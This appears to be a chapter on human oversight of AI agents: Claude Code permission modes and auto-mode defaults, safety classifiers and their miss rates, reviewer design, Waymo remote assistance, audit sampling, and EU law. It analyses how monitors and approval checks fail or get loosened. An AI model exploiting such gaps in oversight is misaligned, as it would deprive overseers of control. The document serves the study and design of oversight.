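Individual users know best whether they wanted an action. But they also experience every interruption, while the damage from a bad setting may fall on their employer or its customers. They are therefore likely to loosen the setting over time, as Claude Code's users have done. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had a rule letting shell commands run without a prompt in June 2026, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

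In the February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people around their tenth session.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models also improved over those months, so staff may have had less to correct.

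There are several reasons to be cautious about the favourable interpretation. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people eventually changing a setting they had never liked. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And in Anthropic's grouping of the common reasons for interrupting, the largest group was supplying missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the listed reasons was to stop something dangerous. The interruptions are good evidence that people follow the work, but they don't show that people would catch a harmful command, which may finish before anyone can react.

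People were also less involved in harder work. On the public interface, they were involved in some way in 87% of actions towards the simplest goals and 67% of those towards complex ones. Claude made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true figures may be lower.

Only 0.8% of the actions on that interface appeared irreversible, so a loose setting would usually have let through reversible actions. But a user who switches off her prompts also switches them off for the irreversible actions. At that rate, a day of 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones.

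Users who skip prompts aren't necessarily careless. A programmer experimenting in an isolated copy of a project loses little by skipping them, and she is the person best placed to know that the copy is isolated. But the same keystroke also skips prompts on a machine connected to her employer's live systems, where she would be accepting a risk on other people's behalf.

### How Anthropic changed the default

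Providers set most thresholds, because people who never open the settings get the default. In March 2026, Anthropic described its default of asking before every file change and shell command as "purposefully conservative". Auto mode was then an optional preview. On Team plans, an administrator had to approve it before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026).

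On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. People who had already chosen a different default kept it, though Anthropic asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. Auto mode initially stayed optional on Enterprise plans and through cloud platforms so that administrators could review it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps for individual and Team customers a week later. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it became the default in their organisations.

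By November, auto mode was the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic's current guide, *Permission modes*, lists one exception: organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in manual mode.

In March, everyone on a Team plan kept manual approval unless their administrator allowed auto mode, but by August, about five months later, everyone who hadn't chosen otherwise got auto mode unless the administrator turned it off. A busy administrator might not have noticed the change.

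The change has the least effect on people who had loosened their settings the most. Someone who had made skipping all checks her default keeps that default unless she accepts the offer to switch to auto mode, which is stricter. A programmer who had never changed the settings, and who may have read each command carefully, moves to auto mode automatically. She can switch back to manual mode, but many command prompts there now include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so she could easily undo her decision when she is tired.

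### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic's managed settings let an organisation fix some Claude Code settings for its staff, overriding those of projects and individual users. An administrator can forbid auto mode and the mode that skips checks, and can make Claude Code ignore permission rules that users or projects have written. If she forbids auto mode while a session is running in it, the session leaves auto mode as soon as the new setting arrives. In older versions, the session stayed in auto mode until it ended.

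| Decision in Claude Code | User | Administrator | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode in which a session starts | Can choose | Can set a default | Sets the built-in default |
| Use of auto mode | Can leave it | Can forbid it | Can turn it off from its servers |
| Skipping permission checks | Can choose it unless forbidden | Can forbid it | Keeps a few prompts and refusals |
| Rules that let commands run | Can write them | Can make the software ignore them | Suspends very broad ones in auto mode |
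| Number of blocks before prompts return | No control | No control | Fixes it at 3 in a row or 20 in total |

Setting a default is much weaker than forbidding the alternatives. If an administrator makes manual mode the default, a user can still start a session in another mode or change modes with a keystroke. To make people approve commands themselves, the administrator has to forbid both auto mode and the mode that skips checks, and disregard the users' own rules. Anthropic explains that an administrator who is worried about only a few kinds of command can leave auto mode on and require a person's approval for those.

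A project's files can't turn on auto mode, or the mode that skips checks, for whoever opens the project. Otherwise, an attacker could loosen someone's settings by getting that person to download a malicious project. Rules that forbid an action apply in every mode. For the most part, each party can tighten the settings, but the parties above it limit how far it can loosen them.

This pattern is sensible where the main danger is a miss that hurts someone else. In the refund shop, the software firm might allow automatic payments of up to €500, the manager might set the cap at €100, and the clerk might be able to ask to see more claims but not fewer. But the pattern doesn't limit false alarms. If every level can add checks and none has to remove them, honest customers wait longer each year. Someone therefore needs to be responsible for spotting unnecessary checks and have the authority to remove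 them.

### Green's case for institutional oversight

That table has no column for the regulator or the public. In a 2022 article, Green gives both a role, at least for algorithms that governments use. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. By human oversight he means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, which is close to per-decision review.

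Green sorts the policies by how much they require. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen require that people keep their discretion, and the other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

He objects mainly that little evidence supports the policies. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone sign everything the algorithm produces. Some of these laws let people ask for a human review afterwards, but this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom won't know they can ask.

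Discretion doesn't help much if people use it badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted a facial recognition system too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were.

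None of the seven stricter policies defines "meaningful", but they suggest that reviewers should be able to override the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it. Reviewers could override the algorithm in most of the settings where they overrode it badly. Explanations can increase people's trust in an algorithm even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training.

Green's other objection is that these policies make bad algorithms look acceptable. He discusses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the score but set them aside because it relied on judges' discretion to deal with the score's errors. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there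 is no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence, since it can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

Blaming the person who used a system shifts attention away from the people who chose it. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A more diligent detective might have prevented the arrest, but the detective hadn't decided that the police should use such an unreliable system.

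Green accepts that better design could improve human review, for example by asking people to record their own view before they see the algorithm's. He doubts that better design could solve the problem, because checking a prediction can be harder than making one. He adds that even perfect review would not justify an algorithm with an unjust purpose, and would only make the algorithm harder to oppose.

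Green therefore wants the agency to make its case before it uses the algorithm. It would first check whether the use is one that no accuracy could justify. Then it would ask how much individual judgement the decision requires and how far rigorous tests support the algorithm:

- If the decision requires a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- If it requires little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should make most of the decisions. Too much human involvement could make them worse.
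- In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the algorithm should play a part only where research shows that it helps.

An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to test the combination as well as the algorithm. Green suggests quick experiments with laypeople, then experiments with the practitioners who would use the algorithm, and then monitoring once it is deployed. The agency would publish its justification and could not start using the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approved. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. A city department must publish a report on the proposed use. The council then discusses the proposal at a public meeting and can reject it.

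Later evidence supports part of this. Review didn't work in Anthropic's tester study, but the review of saved rules in *VerificAgent* did. These results are stronger support for Green's demand that an agency test its own arrangement than for a general belief that people can't oversee machines.

Anthropic also agrees with Green that the law shouldn't simply require a person to approve every action. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, and asks developers to build the tools for this. Green would go further and let the public refuse the system.

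### Objections to public approval

Waiting for approval can do harm. Green himself cites research in which algorithms made some predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants, so a year's delay could mean a year of worse decisions. He limits the procedure to high-stakes uses, which answers part of the objection. But the procedure was designed for deciding whether to adopt an algorithm, and an agent's settings change far more often than such decisions are made. Anthropic has repeatedly added new categories to its block rules, and no city council could vote on each one. A council could instead approve the agent's purpose, the highest acceptable rate for each kind of error, and the official in charge. That official could adjust the thresholds within those limits.

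A council may also lack the expertise to judge a classifier, but it needs little expertise to judge the part that involves values. Specialists have to measure whether an agent would wrongly refuse 5% of honest claimants, but they have no special authority on whether 5% is acceptable. The greater danger is that an agency presents its results selectively. "Blocks 89% of dangerous commands" and "misses one in nine" describe the same classifier, and either figure can look good if the agency leaves out how many harmless actions the classifier blocks. Councillors should ask for both error rates, measured by someone outside the agency.

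Organised interests might dominate the process, as Green's own account of the EU's AI Act illustrates. A coalition of 62 civil society groups called for bans before the European Commission published its proposal, but the proposal permitted most of the uses they named, labelling them "high-risk". Green would give the public power to approve or reject, and the Cambridge procedure does this through elected councillors. His model for state and federal agencies, the American notice-and-comment procedure, is weaker. An agency has to publish a proposed rule, accept comments and explain how the final rule responds to them, and courts often check whether it did. But the agency still makes the decision, so a well-funded vendor and an agency that wants the system could get their way if they answered the comments carefully.

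Private companies are the hardest case, because Green's procedure is for government. He says much of his criticism of human review also applies outside government, but this doesn't mean a shop should hold a vote on refunds. Its customers can go to another shop, whereas people who need welfare payments can't choose another welfare office. The shop could still adopt the half of his proposal that concerns evidence by testing its clerk and agent together and publishing how often they refuse honest claims.

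Outsiders, such as people whose records a coding agent leaks, can't protect themselves by going elsewhere. Protecting them is the strongest reason for a regulator to set an outer limit on private uses. Within that limit, the provider should set a cautious default and publish both error rates, since only it has the data. The deploying organisation should choose the working threshold, because it knows what its own systems and promises are worth. Users can reasonably choose their own settings where mistakes are reversible and affect only their own work. This division gives each party a decision it has the knowledge to make, but there would still be disagreements, particularly over how much a regulator should leave to companies that profit from loose settings.

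### Changing a threshold

Whoever sets the thresholds will need to revise them, because fraudsters adapt, models improve and prices rise. Each threshold should have a named owner with the authority to reverse a change. Each change should have recorded reasons, a test before release and a review date.

Suppose the refund manager wants to raise his cap from €100 to €150. The shop has recorded 1,200 claims a month in that range, with an average value of €125, and about 0.5% of them are fraudulent. Reviewing them costs €1,200 a month, and the clerk catches 90% of the roughly six frauds, which saves the shop about €675. The manager therefore expects to save €525 a month by letting the agent pay these claims without review, and about 1,194 honest customers would get their money sooner.

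He should write all of this down so that his successor knows why the cap is €150. Before raising it, he can run the new rule on last quarter's claims without paying anyone and see which claims the clerk would no longer have seen. Old claims can't show how fraudsters will respond once they notice the new cap, so he should also schedule a review for three months later. On these figures, the clerk's reviews would again save at least as much as they cost if fraud rose above 0.89%, or about 11 cases a month. Recording that number in advance will make it harder for him to explain away a bad quarter. Someone also has to keep following up the payments the clerk no longer sees.

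Anthropic did much of this for its August change. The company published its reasons and ran several tests beforehand. Apollo Research retested the strengthened classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the earlier one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier one had caught. Reporting the loss along with the gain was good practice, because changing a filter usually makes something worse. Anthropic also introduced the new default in stages, which gave later customers time to learn from earlier ones.

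The announcement credits an author and several contributors but doesn't name anyone as responsible for the default. It gives no date for reconsidering it and no error rate at which Anthropic would go back to manual approval. The company can turn auto mode off from its own servers, so it could reverse the change quickly, but customers can't know what would persuade it to do so.

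## Who reviews the escalated cases, and who checks the reviewers?

Even a well-set threshold only determines which cases a person reviews. When the refund shop reviewed every claim, its clerks read 2,000 a day, most of them easy. Now the agent pays easy claims itself, such as one for €15 socks with a clear photograph of the hole, and one clerk reads 240 a day. She gets claims like a €900 phone, a customer's third request this month, or a photograph that someone may have doctored. These claims are more likely to be fraudulent, so she has more reason to look closely, but each one takes longer and she sees few ordinary claims to compare them with.

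Other reviewers spend most of their time waiting. A Drexel University professor, cited in the business magazine Inc. Russia, says an AI system may work reliably for months, so the person checking it learns that her checks rarely change the result. When the system fails, her employer expects her to step in with little recent practice. The case may also have a long history. In its February study, Anthropic found that in the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping had nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. A user who returns after 45 minutes has to work out what the agent has done before she can judge its proposed next step.

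Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things oversight can achieve, in order of difficulty. In a *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In *error detection*, the person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. *Synergy* means that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. When the agent escalates a claim because it can't read the receipt, that is a handover. If the agent would have paid the claim but the manager's rule sends it to the clerk anyway, the clerk's task is error detection, which requires being suspicious of work that looks finished. Someone may be good at only one of these tasks, so the manager should know which he is hiring for.

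### What a reviewer needs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and others. She needs *causal power*, the means to intervene, and *epistemic access*, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it. She also needs *self-control*, which exhaustion or drink can take away, and *fitting intentions*, the motivation to do the job properly. All four are necessary, so a shop can't make up for a clerk's missing evidence by giving her more authority.

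The evidence, expertise and time that people usually want reviewers to have mostly serve the second condition. Authority serves the first, but it can exist only on paper. In FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, the lawyer Arthur Sidney points out that a reviewer can satisfy a legal requirement while lacking the institutional support to challenge the system. Suppose the clerk can approve a claim with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, and her manager counts the claims she closes per hour. She has the power to refuse, but each refusal takes longer and lowers her count. The manager could ask for a one-line reason for approvals and refusals alike, and stop counting claims per hour.

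Employers find the fourth condition the hardest to supply, because they can't order anyone to care. Faas and colleagues studied it in workshops with four groups of three people, all with expertise in psychology or computer science. Each participant first oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests, with a sample solution and 20 minutes to check the points it had given to 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to check the grades. The participants then discussed what would have helped and designed a better interface on paper.

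Many of the reviewers checked every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they could choose where to look. Some searched for undeserved points where they knew the AI was weak, some concentrated on borderline grades, and others picked tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The last approach is risky because the cases that keep a reviewer interested may not be the ones with errors.

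The participants wanted to understand their role and how the AI reached its grades, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange views with other overseers and with the AI. The study involved only twelve people and paper prototypes. It gives evidence about what makes the work bearable, but doesn't show whether a better interface would help overseers catch more errors. Still, some of these wishes are easy to grant. The refund manager could show his clerk which kinds of claim the agent gets wrong, and tell her a month later whether the phone she refused to pay for turned up on an auction site. She would learn from this and care more about the work.

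### Five possible reviewers

Besides the clerk, an organisation can send an escalated case to the person who gave the agent its task, one of its own specialists, a central team, an outside body, or a second AI system whose record people inspect.

| Reviewer | Main strength | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| User who gave the task | Knows what she asked for | Wants the task finished, and the harm may fall on others |
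| Specialist in the deploying organisation | Knows its systems, customers and professional rules | Works with the people whose project she would delay |
| Central team | Sees many cases and can cover nights and absences | Its managers may judge it on speed and cost |
| Outside body | Gains nothing from a particular approval | May depend on the company for fees or information |
| Another AI system | Reads every case quickly and doesn't tire | The firm that supplies it may also sell the agent |

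Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the agent. But watching an agent edit a web page all week teaches a user little about how to judge a command that changes her employer's payment records. A database specialist should review that command, preferably one who doesn't share the user's deadline.

People who inspect an AI reviewer's record will start with its refusals, because there are few of them and people usually complain about them. In OpenAI's snapshot of its own use, the reviewing agent refused 7 requests and approved 713. Any harm it let through would be among the 713, so the inspectors have to read some of those as well. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, recommends that a different system run the second check. This should help if the two systems make different mistakes. A company would have to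 test whether they do, because models from different firms may have learned from much of the same material.

Most organisations will need several of these reviewers. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a domain expert could take the borderline cases and a compliance officer could monitor whether the operators and developers are talking to each other. Without this monitoring, the clerk may refuse the same kind of bad claim every day for a year without the agent's developers ever hearing about it.

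### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis already rely on a central team. When a car is stuck, or its software has low confidence in how to proceed, it can contact a remote assistant. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, the largest American operator had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one assistant for every 43 vehicles. The number of cars on the road per assistant must be somewhat lower, because some of the fleet will be charging or under repair.

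Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars continuously. The car's software decides when to ask an assistant for specific information and whether to use the answer. The refund clerk has more power, since her refusal is final. Waymo's staff have almost no direct control over a car. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but they have done so only in training. Tesla's operators have more control. The company told the office of Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, that they can take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 mph.

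We can't tell from staffing figures alone how much the cars depend on people. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars give over 400,000 rides a week, so there are at most about 1.8 minutes of assistance available per ride. Suppose each request takes one minute. If the assistants are busy half the time, they answer about 353,000 requests a week, or nearly nine for every ten rides. If they are busy 5% of the time, they answer about one request for every eleven rides.

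Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their assistants intervene, and all seven refused to answer, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Markey is a critic of the industry, and frequent requests alone wouldn't show that the cars are unsafe. A car that requests help whenever it is uncertain may be safer than one that proceeds without it. But outsiders need the rate to judge whether 70 people are enough. Outside reviewers usually have this problem, because they can examine only what a company discloses or the law lets them demand.

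Averages also don't show how bad the worst hour can be. Suppose a power cut knocks out a city's traffic lights and 300 cars send a request in the same minute. If all 70 assistants were free and each answer took a minute, the last cars would wait four minutes. The companies told Markey's office that their cars often respond to a lost or slow connection by reaching a "minimal risk condition", which typically means pulling off to the side of the road. That is a sensible default for one car, but 300 cars looking for somewhere to pull over in the dark could create another problem, so an operator should plan its staffing around such surges.

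The companies also said that their software would ignore dangerous advice. In response, Markey's office cites a case investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. One case can't show how often this happens, but it reveals a weakness in the idea that the car and the assistant check each other. The car requests help when its software is uncertain, and that uncertainty makes the software less able to detect a wrong answer.

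Markey's office couldn't determine whether that assistant held an American driving licence or whether the picture on the screen was out of date, both of which affect epistemic access. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo requires them to hold a local licence, not an American one. The typical one-way delay on their connection is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. Research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote advice. A quarter-second delay probably matters little when the car has stopped, and an assistant's unfamiliarity with American rules about school buses could matter much more.

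Waymo has a separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, that deals with collisions, the police and towing. This in effect sorts escalations by the expertise they require, so the person who answers a question about a blocked lane doesn't also have to manage a crash.

### Where the human time goes

Waymo's figures don't measure how much supervision a company needs once agents do most of its work. Neely, citing the writer Marek Kowalkiewicz, says the share of Anthropic's agent sessions spent on "meta work" rose from 10% to 22% in six months. He describes this work as managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output.

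The figure comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study that Anthropic published about its own staff. It describes meta-work as building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring the pipelines they work in. A Spanish-language summary in Diario TI, *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, also counts writing instructions, coordinating several agents and reviewing their results as meta-work, and dates the rise from autumn 2025 to spring 2026. The percentages are shares of *interactive* sessions, in which an employee directs the agent. They exclude agents that run by themselves and don't measure shares of employees' working time.

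So the figure doesn't mean that employees spend 22% of their time reviewing agents. The category also includes design work, since it counts writing a standing instruction as well as reading an agent's output. But the figure does show that supervision didn't shrink as the agents improved. Agents' working hours grew quickly over the same period, so the total amount of meta-work probably more than doubled.

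Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. They also report that agents spend about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, but this figure is less informative because, as Neely notes, it includes time after someone has gone home for the night.

Firms will also need new reviewers. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, while hiring managers put more emphasis on judgement. Diario TI cautions that the study doesn't show that AI caused the fall. The study also covers only one company, which builds the agents it uses. But people usually acquire judgement by doing routine work under someone who has it. A firm that gives the routine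 work to agents may find in ten years that it has nobody to review the hard cases, unless it pays beginners to do some work that agents could do faster.

### Planted cases and second readings

The refund manager can't find out how good his clerk is by counting her refusals. A clerk who refuses few claims may be careless, or the agent may be sending her honest ones. He could check a random sample of her decisions, but it would contain few frauds. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example about automated graders that applies equally to people. If 20 of 1,000 items are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two of them, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

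Planted cases solve this because the manager already knows they are fraudulent. He could invent a customer, attach a doctored photograph, and arrange for any payment to go back to the shop. He needs many such cases to measure the clerk's catch rate precisely. If she catches 18 out of 20, her true rate could easily be anywhere from 70% to 97%, while catching 90 out of 100 narrows the range to between 83% and 94%. At two planted claims a day, the larger test takes 50 working days.

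The planted claims must also resemble real ones. If they all come from accounts opened last week, the clerk may learn to spot new accounts, and her score will rise even though she catches no more real fraud. He should also trace a refused claim through to the payment system, because a clerk who catches every planted fraud still protects nobody if the system never receives her refusals. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the action.

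In a second reading, another clerk judges the same claim without seeing the first decision, which might otherwise sway her. The obvious thing to measure is how often they agree, but that can mislead. In another of Jarmak's examples, two graders both pass 85 items out of 100, both reject 5 and disagree on 10. They agree 90% of the time. But each passes 90% of the items, so if they decided at random at those rates they would still agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A standard correction for this, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the most there could be:

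(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

This is a much less impressive score on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two graders can agree 100% of the time by passing everything, without detecting any problems.

Second readings can also help estimate how many cases both readers missed. Suppose the first clerk finds 30 frauds in a batch and the second finds 24, with 20 found by both. The first clerk found 20 of the second's 24, or 83%. If she also found 83% of all the frauds in the batch, it contains 36. Together the clerks found 34, so they both missed about two.

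The estimate assumes that a fraud one clerk misses is no harder than average for the other to catch. Anthropic's tester study shows how badly this assumption can fail, because Anthropic knew the true number of dangerous commands. The classifier stopped 937 and people refused 143, including 137 that the classifier also stopped. The method would give a total of 978, with 35 missed by both. In fact there were 1,053, and both missed 110. Because people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, the manager might learn more by giving the second clerk different evidence, such as the delivery record and the customer's earlier claims.

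### Sampling the cases nobody saw

Planted cases and second readings test how well the clerk reviews the claims that reach her, but they don't cover the claims that the agent paid without asking. Somebody also has to draw a random sample of the claims the agent never escalated and check each one properly.

Suppose the auditor checks n of these claims and finds nothing wrong. Let q be the share of all unescalated claims that are bad. The chance that one randomly chosen claim is good is 1 − q, and the chance that all n are good is (1 − q)ⁿ. She wants to know how high q could be before a clean sample would be a surprise, say a result with only a 5% chance:

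(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, an auditor who finds no harm in 3,000 sampled cases can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. If she finds one harmful case, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

This miss rate is a share of all the cases let through, while the 17% that Anthropic first reported for its classifier was a share of the harmful actions. Confusing the two can make a clean sample look far better than it is. In the earlier day of 10,000 agent actions, 10 were harmful, so the miss rate would have been 0.1% even with the classifier switched off. A clean sample of 3,000 therefore couldn't show that the classifier was catching any harmful actions.

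With the classifier on, about 1.7 harmful actions got through, or 0.017%. To show that the rate was below 0.02%, an auditor would have to review 15,000 randomly sampled actions and find none harmful, which would take 125 hours at thirty seconds each. She would probably find two or three harmful ones among them and need a larger sample. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to show that a rare disaster is rare enough, though it is good at ruling out common harms.

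The rule works well for refunds. The agent pays about 42,000 claims a month that fall below the threshold. A miss rate of 0.1% would mean 42 bad payments, or about €2,500 if the average is €60. Checking 3,000 claims at €1 each would cost more than that, so the manager might spread the sample over a year, at about eight claims a day. It would then take longer to notice if fraudsters found a gap.

All of this assumes that the auditor recognises harm when she sees it. If she recognises only a share s of it, the limit becomes 3/(ns). If s is 60%, a clean sample of 3,000 puts the miss rate below 0.17%. If s is the testers' 13.6%, the limit is about 0.7%, seven times the 0.1% for an auditor who recognises every harm. The manager can measure s without a second auditor by slipping frauds he already knows about into her sample too. If she finds 45 out of 50, he can use 90%, and the limit is about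 0.11%.

Even a perfect auditor who read one case at a time would miss some harms, such as the secretary agent's neglect of students. To see them, she needs aggregate figures, such as the share of students and the share of journalists who got a meeting.

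## What does the law require, and at which level?

For some decisions, the law narrows the refund shop's choice of approvals, limits and audits. The European Union has two main rules, and a company can comply with one while breaking the other. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions about individual people that a machine makes alone. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

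Refunds raise few of these issues. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by the laws that apply to them. A customer-service agent that processes refunds has to comply with the GDPR, and the AI Act requires that customers know they are dealing with a machine. But the agent becomes high-risk if it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance. Suppose the shop also lets customers pay for a €500 coat in instalments, and its agent decides who qualifies. The agent is now judging creditworthiness, and both rules matter.

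### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

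The EU's highest court, the CJEU, interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and demanded that it erase the data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

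The court held that Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score, and SCHUFA's scoring was automated. To assess the effects, the court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. It concluded that when a score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

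The court reasoned that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ. The bank might have to, but it generally wouldn't have the information to do so.

This matters to anyone who adds a person at the end of an automated process and expects the law to treat the result as a human decision. Suppose the shop's clerk signs every refusal of instalments and follows the agent's score 99 times out of 100. Calling the score a recommendation doesn't settle whether the decision is human. The ruling doesn't decide the shop's case, because the court didn't say how often a score must be followed to count as decisive, and it was dealing with two separate companies. But its reasoning about determining influence seems to apply at least as well when one company both produces the score and makes the decision.

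EU data-protection authorities had already taken a similar position in guidelines from 2018. They hold that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A clerk who approves everything without reading would not meet these requirements. The wording of Article 22 would allow such a clerk, as Baum and Laux rightly object, but the authorities read the article more strictly.

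Even on the stricter reading, Article 22 sets no standard for how often the human reviewer must be right. The article would probably not apply to decisions reviewed by a clerk who reads every application and has full authority to disagree, even if she caught as few errors as Anthropic's testers did.

The article also does not always require a person to act beforehand. If the shop relies on the contract or consent exception, its agent can refuse customers by itself. The shop must then at least let a refused customer obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. So the rule that people most often associate with a human in the loop lets the shop show employees only the refusals that customers dispute.

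The court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company that fits none of the exceptions is breaking the law even if the affected person never invokes the article. This partly answers Green's objection that a right to review burdens people who may not know they have it, though the objection still applies when a company qualifies for an exception.

The European Commission has proposed loosening the rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. In March, EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that national governments negotiating in the Council appeared to have removed the change to Article 22 from a compromise text. EDRi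 welcomed this. A negotiating draft can change again, and neither the proposal nor the compromise text changed the law.

### Systems that people can effectively oversee

Article 14 begins with requirements for the system as a whole rather than for individual decisions. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

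Under Article 14(3), oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The firm that sells the instalment agent might build in a screen that holds refusals until someone has read them. Or it might instruct the deployer to have a trained employee check a sample each week. Both would be oversight measures under the Act, but only the first involves approving individual decisions.

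Article 14(4) lists five things the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The list is taken from the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that includes changes up to July 2026. The last column of the table applies each item to the instalment agent.

| Paragraph | The overseer must be able to | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | Notice that refusals have doubled since Monday |
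| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | See how often she accepted a score that turned out to be wrong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 62 means a 62% chance of repayment |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Grant instalments to a customer whom the agent refused |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt the agent and hold all pending applications |

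The five require her to be able to intervene in a particular case, but not to approve each output before it takes effect. A manager who can only rewrite the rules once a month would therefore struggle to meet (d).

The deployer's main duty, under Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). If the shop appoints a clerk who can't override the agent or has no time to look at its output, the shop is at fault, not the software firm. The firm would be at fault if the clerk had time and authority but her screen showed only the word "refused".

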